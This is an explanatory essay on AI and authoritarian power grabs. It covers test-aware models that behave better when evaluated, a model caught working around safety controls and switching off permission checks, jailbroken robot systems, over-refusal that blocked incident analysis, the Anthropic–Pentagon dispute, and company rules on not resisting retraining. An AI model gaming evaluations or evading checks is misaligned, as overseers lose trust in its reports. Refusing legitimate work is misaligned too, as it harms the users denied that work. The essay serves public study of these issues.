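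A robot run by a safety-trained model isn't necessarily safe either. In 2024 Alexander Robey and colleagues used jailbreaking prompts on three robot systems run by language models, including a Unitree robot dog, and often got them to accept every harmful instruction they tried. Those models are now old, and although PowerBench and the Dictatorship Eval are newer, both test text and code. They therefore don't show whether a model that refuses to plan a crackdown would also refuse to steer a patrol robot during one.

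### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better in tests than in real use. Suppose a model would help with 30% of real requests to rig an election, but refuses whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, researchers will see it help only 6% of the time and could underestimate the real rate by a factor of five.

Anthropic admits that flaws in its simulated computers can reveal to the model that it is being tested. It also looked for cases in which Mythos 5.1, during training, wrote about being graded even though its instructions didn't mention a grader. At the start of one stage of training, this happened in most of the long programming tasks. In exercises meant to teach good behaviour, the rate was about 5% at the end of training. These figures count only what the model wrote, so they would miss any recognition it didn't express.

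The evidence on whether the problem is growing is mixed. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 4.8* that Opus 4.8 mentioned being tested more often than other recent models did, though one set of Anthropic's data suggested the opposite. The *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that models may be aware of being tested more often than Anthropic believes.

A test can also make a model look worse than it is, because the model may agree to something harmful after deciding that the scenario isn't real. Anthropic now measures this behavior separately and found that Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 did it much less than Mythos 5. Mistaking a real situation for a test is also dangerous in a system that controls machines. If a model believed that a real order to clear a square was only a drill, it might carry out the order without objecting.

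The choice of scenarios affects the results too. Anthropic warns on its alignment blog that its researchers deliberately search for interesting failures and adjust scenario details to suit particular models. The failure rates therefore don't measure how often deployed systems fail, and differences between models may partly reflect which ones the researchers worked with.

Studying what models do in ordinary work can reduce these problems. Anthropic monitors its staff's use of its models, and caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety controls, or switching off permission checks for its helpers, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. This is better evidence about everyday behaviour than a simulation. But it provides little evidence about how models respond to the orders that matter most here, such as a request to help with a coup, because Anthropic's engineers rarely give them.

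### A safeguard or an unelected power

Hall sets out two views on whether models should refuse authoritarian requests. One is that models do more and more work for people, so they need sound values or they will become tools for anyone with bad intentions. The other is that private companies shouldn't decide which requests an elected government may make. A request to "optimize citizen engagement scoring" could describe ordinary administration or repression, and the model often can't tell which. Hall thinks both views are partly right. He wants models to recognise what they are helping to build, and democratic institutions to decide what should follow.

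Refusals can also help the powerful. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about online content, asked ten commercial models for political material such as critical pamphlets, limericks and reasons to join a protest. According to Slashdot's *New Free Speech Concern*, the models were more than twice as likely to refuse to criticise a leader or government that restricts speech. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) points out that such a refusal can affect every product built on the model and users may never notice. In the imaginary city, a model that refused to open the hall because the organiser's meeting sounded like unrest would help a dictator, whereas refusing to lock her out would protect her.

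Some patterns of refusal don't reflect anybody's decision. Martorell and colleagues found that models were slightly more willing to help people from other countries take power from Americans than the reverse. American and Chinese models showed the same pattern, so companies in both countries probably didn't intend it, and no voters chose it.

Live in the Future makes the more practical objection that the training that makes a model refuse a dictator also makes it refuse legitimate work. It cites a July 2026 break-in by an AI agent at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When the company's staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked them because the evidence contained malicious code, so they used the Chinese model GLM 5.2 instead.

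The Dictatorship Eval scores only how models respond to authoritarian requests, so it can't establish how often they refuse harmless ones. PowerBench gives some support to the concern that models refuse too much, since the models that refused power grabs most often also tended to refuse sensitive requests that shifted no power. Anthropic, however, reports that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests about sensitive subjects.

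Hugging Face could switch to another model. When people can switch, a model that refuses has little power over them, but its refusal is also a weak safeguard, because a would-be dictator can switch too. Under a single controller nobody could switch, so a refusal would protect people better but also give the model more power over them. The effect of a refusal would then depend largely on whether people could still do the job by hand. If a model refuses to lock a hall, a caretaker with a key can still carry out a lawful order to close it, and a court can ask her why she did. Without a caretaker or a key, the model's refusal blocks lawful and unlawful orders alike, and whoever trains the model decides when it refuses.

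## Who sets the limits: laws, company rules and disputes

The maker of a model decides what the model refuses only as long as nobody can overrule the maker. In 2026 the US government tried to overrule Anthropic, and the lawsuits that followed showed a good deal about who can set or remove limits on an AI system.

### Two uses that Anthropic refused

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms let the Department use Claude for offensive cyber operations and analysing foreign intelligence. The terms had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare,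 in which an AI system chooses and attacks a target without a human decision.

Only the contract enforced these two limits. The Department uses a version called Claude Gov, and Anthropic can't see what officials ask it. Anthropic also can't alter an installed copy or shut it down. The model can only be changed by replacing it with a new one, which the Department and its cloud suppliers test first. This protects the Department from sabotage by its supplier, but it also means Anthropic can't tell whether officials are keeping to the contract.

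In autumn 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. Amodei argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to cover, and that Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill people unsupervised. He repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told his officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract.

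Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Department had other suppliers and would never give them a veto over it. He said that if Anthropic didn't give way by 5 pm on 27 February, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label intended for suppliers who might sabotage government systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential goods, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. He was therefore threatening to treat Claude as either too dangerous to use or essential. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

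### The blacklisting

At 3:47 pm on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Department of War and others to phase it out. He threatened to use "the Full Power of the Presidency" if the company didn't cooperate in the meantime. About an hour later, Hegseth forbade every company that did business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic, so a firm that made army boots couldn't have used Claude for its accounts.

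The Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies stopped using Claude within days. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, relying on a four-page memo in which his under secretary, Emil Michael, described Anthropic as hostile. The next morning, Michael emailed the company to say that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

### Two courts and two statutes

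Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Department had invoked two laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. The laws define a supply chain risk differently.

| | District court, California | D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Early decision | Suspended the government's measures on 26 March | Declined to suspend the designation on 8 April |
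| Main ruling | Mostly for Anthropic, 27 August | For the government by two votes to one, 25 September |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also noted that the Department had granted Anthropic a top-secret clearance, after 18 months of vetting, while the same restrictions were in force. By the end of the case, the government had largely abandoned its claim that Anthropic could access installed models, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Its remaining argument was that it could no longer trust the company.

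The appeals judges took the government's doubts more seriously. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. There was also a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in a military operation then under way abroad. The majority held that the Department had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, not for its opinions.

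Lin gave the same incidents much less weight. In one, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. In the other, an Anthropic executive asked a software vendor about the operation, but Amodei assured the Department before the blacklisting that he had no objection to Claude's use in it.

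Part of the disagreement comes from the wording of the statutes, since "any person" is broader than "an adversary". The appeals court was also reluctant to interfere during a war. In April, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, it had weighed financial harm to one company against judges managing how the Department obtains AI during a conflict. But even the broader statute is about people who might sabotage or manipulate a product, and Anthropic had announced its restrictions openly. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, as writing that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) similarly argues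 that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words suggest it had other threats in mind.

Both cases were still open at the start of December 2026. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal against Lin's ruling. In September, Michael insisted that Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case it had lost. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Department could keep Claude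 out of its own supply chain, but Lin's ruling had struck down Hegseth's wider boycott.

### Should a company or a government decide?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations and wrote that "unelected tech executives" would not decide what the armed forces do. His objection has considerable force, because voters can remove a president but not Amodei. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told the Department in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two bans. Although Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any role in operations beyond its usage policy, an officer facing an incoming missile would not want to have to call a supplier for an exception.

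The government also worried about what Anthropic might refuse next. A military that depends on a supplier's judgement has to plan for that judgement to change. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the appeals court there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

Anthropic replied that it accepted the Department's authority over military decisions, but that it knew better than anyone how its models fail. Suppliers can normally choose what to sell, and customers can go elsewhere. "Lawful" may be a weak limit on a government, because its lawyers are usually the first to decide what the law allows, and people who don't know they are under surveillance can't challenge it in court. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic, in its request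 for a rehearing, warned that American companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did a group of retired military officers and Rozenshtein, the law professor who had warned that AI could strengthen the presidency.

The two sides disagree less than their insults suggest. Lin wrote that the Department may choose any AI supplier it likes, and Anthropic had offered to leave, so much of the legal dispute was about how severely a government may punish a supplier for refusing its demands. The rulings don't settle whether the government may use AI for mass surveillance.

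One company's refusal is therefore a fairly weak safeguard against dictatorship. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. It said the deal included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed in a leaked memo as "safety theater". If every capable supplier refused, the refusal would be effective, but a handful of executives would be overruling an elected government. Congress could avoid both problems by banning the two uses. The ban would apply no matter which company supplied the model, and voters could hold legislators responsible for it.

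### Switching off a model

On 12 June 2026, with both lawsuits still undecided, the government used a different power against Anthropic. It issued an export-control order barring all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even those inside the United States or working for the company. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because it couldn't reliably check users' nationality.

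The government feared that hostile users could get around the models' safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complains that the government's letter gave no details. Anthropic believed the order was based on one narrow technique, which had turned up a few minor software flaws that other companies' models could also find. It said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. Anthropic complied anyway, and hundreds of millions of people lost access to Fable 5.

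The government first let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5, then lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and access returned the next day. The commerce secretary said officials had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic promised to give the authorities early access to its future models. The German broadcaster DW reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

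The order is evidence that a state can stop a leading AI company from offering a model within hours, without first seizing a data centre or winning a court case. That power might reassure people who fear a company that runs a city's machines, but it could also help a president who wanted to become a dictator, because he could threaten to shut down any supplier that refused to cooperate. There is no evidence that this was the purpose in June, but Bove reports, citing Politico, that Amodei had earlier resisted a request to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Bove also notes the continuing risk that the government could switch off Anthropic's models whenever it wanted.

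The power also works best on models that a company runs for its customers. The supplier can't shut down a copy like Claude Gov, so that copy would keep working unless the customer also obeyed the order. A city that owned a copy of the model that runs its controller would be safe from a foreign government's order, even if its mayor was misusing the model.

### Rules that companies write for themselves

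Anthropic trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution, and published a new version in January 2026. It lists a few things Claude must never do, whoever asks. One is to help any person or group seize illegitimate and extreme control over a society, an army or an economy. Anthropic names itself among the groups that might try. Claude is meant to refuse orders that soldiers or officials might once have refused, an idea also found in the report on AI-enabled coups.

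In less extreme cases, Claude has to judge whether an attempt to gain power is legitimate. The constitution directs it to consider whether people use fair means such as winning elections, whether courts and the press can still hold them to account, and whether they act openly. These tests are sensible but require information that a model often lacks. For example, a model that controls doors might receive an order to close one hall but no information that the police had closed six others.

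OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. Since September 2025 it has included red lines that apply to all uses of the company's models. OpenAI promises not to let anyone use its models for persecution or mass surveillance, or to erode people's participation in civic life. The Model Spec also ranks instructions, so that OpenAI's most basic rules override a business customer's, which normally override an ordinary user's. The red lines focus on what a ruler might do with power, while Anthropic's rule also covers how someone gains it. If a chief executive made an illegitimate attempt to control a country's infrastructure using AI, and succeeded without persecuting anybody, Anthropic's rule would clearly apply, but OpenAI's red lines might not.

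The companies can change either document without asking anyone outside. For the change to take full effect, they would also have to retrain their models, which takes longer and involves more people who might object. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude may refuse an order from Anthropic but should not resist being retrained or shut down. This is sensible because a model with mistaken values shouldn't be able to protect them, but it means that the company's leaders could respond to a refusal by training a model that doesn't refuse. If Claude has strong evidence that someone has bypassed Anthropic's official procedures, it is supposed to stop helping, though still without resisting.

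The constitution covers Claude's general-access models, but Anthropic also makes some specialised models that don't fully fit it. We therefore can't be sure from the constitution how a model built for a ministry would behave. Even in the general-access models, a written rule works only as well as training has taught the model to follow it, and tests show that disguised requests can get around the rule.

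The commitment signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 is weaker still, because it is only "morally binding". A customer can sue a company for breaking a contract, whereas a signatory who breaks this commitment risks little more than embarrassment. Embarrassment can restrain a company that needs to recruit engineers and keep its customers, but it would do much less to restrain a leader already prepared to break the law.

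### California and the freeways

Outside authorities have more practical control over driverless cars. In November 2026 California banned Waymo from using freeways. Companies need the state's permission to operate driverless cars there, so it could make Waymo keep its cars off those roads without access to the company's software. Central control makes such a ban easy to carry out, as it does an order to clear a street.

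The state can also withdraw permission altogether. In October 2023 it suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, owned by General Motors, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian who had been knocked into its path. Officials said Cruise had at first withheld part of the video of the incident. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a year later.

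A freeway ban is unusually easy to enforce because anyone can see a driverless car breaking it. A rule against delaying particular passengers would be much harder to enforce, and the Cruise case shows that a regulator can't count on getting all of a company's records. The state might hesitate to suspend the cars if half the city needed them to get to work. Congress could also pass a national law that takes these decisions away from the states, and a company with enough influence in Washington would then need to persuade only the federal government.

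### What Europe forbids

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, bans some uses of AI outright, whoever supplies the system. The original bans have applied since February 2025. Several of them would rule out methods like those used in Xinjiang:

- scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified or unrelated penalties
- predicting that someone will commit a crime from profiling or personality alone
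- building face-recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras
- using biometric data, such as a person's face, to infer race, religion, political opinions or trade union membership

The Act also bans police from using live face recognition in public places, with exceptions for finding victims of crimes such as kidnapping, preventing a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and locating suspects in certain serious crimes. A country must pass its own law to allow these exceptions. A judge or an independent authority must then approve each use, though in an emergency the police can start immediately and request approval within 24 hours.

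Companies that break the bans can face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each country decides how far its own public authorities can be fined. The Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Police may search recorded footage under looser rules than those for live video. The Act also doesn't stop one company from running a city's cars, locks and cameras, because it regulates what a system does more than how many systems one operator controls.

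No single government can repeal the Act, which makes it harder to remove than a national law. But a government can test how quickly anyone will enforce it. In 2025 Hungary's parliament banned Pride marches and let the police use face recognition to identify people who took part. Critics argued that this broke the Act because attending a march is not a serious crime. Tens of thousands of people still marched in Budapest that June, and the police later said they would not punish them. The size of the crowd probably protected the marchers more quickly than a European court could have.

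### Armed robots and police robots

The law sets far fewer limits on robots that use force. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires autonomous weapons to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it doesn't define an appropriate level or ban such weapons. The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive itself. Congress has asked it to report any changes within 30 days and, until 2029, to report yearly on the approval and deployment of these weapons. Reporting makes it harder to relax the policy secretly, but Congress would have to pass a law to reverse a change. In November 2025, more than 150 countries backed a United Nations resolution calling for progress towards an agreement on autonomous weapons. The United States and Russia voted against it.

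City councils make many of the rules for police robots. Dallas police used a robot carrying explosives to kill a gunman in 2016. In 2022 San Francisco's supervisors voted to let the police use robots to kill in extreme cases, then reversed themselves a week later after protests. In 2025 North Dakota extended its stalking and harassment offences to cover people who use robots to commit them, one of the few recent state laws on the misuse of robots. The law would help a tenants' organiser if her landlord sent a robot dog to follow her, but it wasn't written to restrain the police.

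In 2022 Boston Dynamics, Unitree and four other robot manufacturers also pledged not to arm their general-purpose robots. Two years later, Chinese soldiers on an exercise in Cambodia displayed a robot dog with a rifle on its back that appeared to be a Unitree model. Unitree said it didn't sell to the military. That could be true even if Unitree made the robot, because buyers can resell robots and aren't bound by the manufacturer's pledge.

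Ordinary product safety law may be more useful. The European Union's new machinery regulation, due to apply from January 2027, requires machines to record evidence of changes to software that affects their safety. The rule is meant to prevent accidents, but the record could also help an investigator identify who reprogrammed a fleet of guard robots, provided the operator couldn't erase it.

### Safeguards and how to undo them

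One safeguard researchers have proposed is for governments and cities to buy AI from several independent suppliers, so that a hidden loyalty in one company's model doesn't affect every machine. The government then has to pay to test each system and make them all work together. The protection is stronger for tasks that need every supplier than for tasks that need only one. Suppose each of three suppliers has an independent 50% chance of refusing to help with a crackdown. If the leader needs all three, there is a 12.5% chance that they all agree. If one is enough, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one agrees. A government can also expel a supplier that refuses, as happened to Anthropic. If governments did this often enough, only obedient suppliers would remain, so the safeguard needs courts or a legislature that can protect the contracts of suppliers that refuse.

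A limit on how many military systems one person may direct would restore some of the old need for cooperation. If an army had 10,000 robots and nobody could command more than 500, an order to all of them would need at least 20 officers. This would slow the army's response, which matters greatly against a missile attack or a swarm of drones. The limit would also be ineffective if one person could send a software update to all 10,000. A head of state could cancel the limit by order if it existed only in military regulations. Cancelling it would be harder if it were set by statute and somebody outside the chain of command held one of the keys needed to approve new software.

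Outside auditors could look for hidden loyalties, ideally with access to the training data, which helped in the experiments on planted loyalties. Giving more people this access makes it easier for spies to steal the model, and careful audits delay useful products. A leader could appoint a friendly auditor, classify the findings or install a different model after the audit. Installing a different model is the easiest of these to prevent, because software can check whether the installed copy matches the audited one. This works only if the people running the check don't answer to the leader.

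Courts and legislatures also need strong AI of their own, or the executive's lawyers and investigators may outpace them. This would cost little by government standards, though judges might come to rely on advice they can't assess. A bigger problem is that the executive often buys the AI for them. In August 2025 Anthropic and the General Services Administration, the executive's purchasing agency, announced an agreement to supply Claude to all three branches of government. After Trump's order the following February, the agency immediately suspended Anthropic's models on the AI platform it runs for the government. A legislature that gets its AI through such an agency could lose access just when it is investigating the president. It would be safer with its own budget, contracts and computers.

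The last and simplest proposal is for a city to require different operators for its cars, locks and cameras. This would be less convenient, and an ambulance crew might have to deal with three control rooms instead of one. A mayor could undo the separation by approving a merger or declaring an emergency, but both are public acts that opponents can challenge. The separation could also end without any decision by the mayor if all three operators gave their passwords to the same AI agent. To prevent that, the city would have to ban shared control as well as shared ownership, and check who was logging in.
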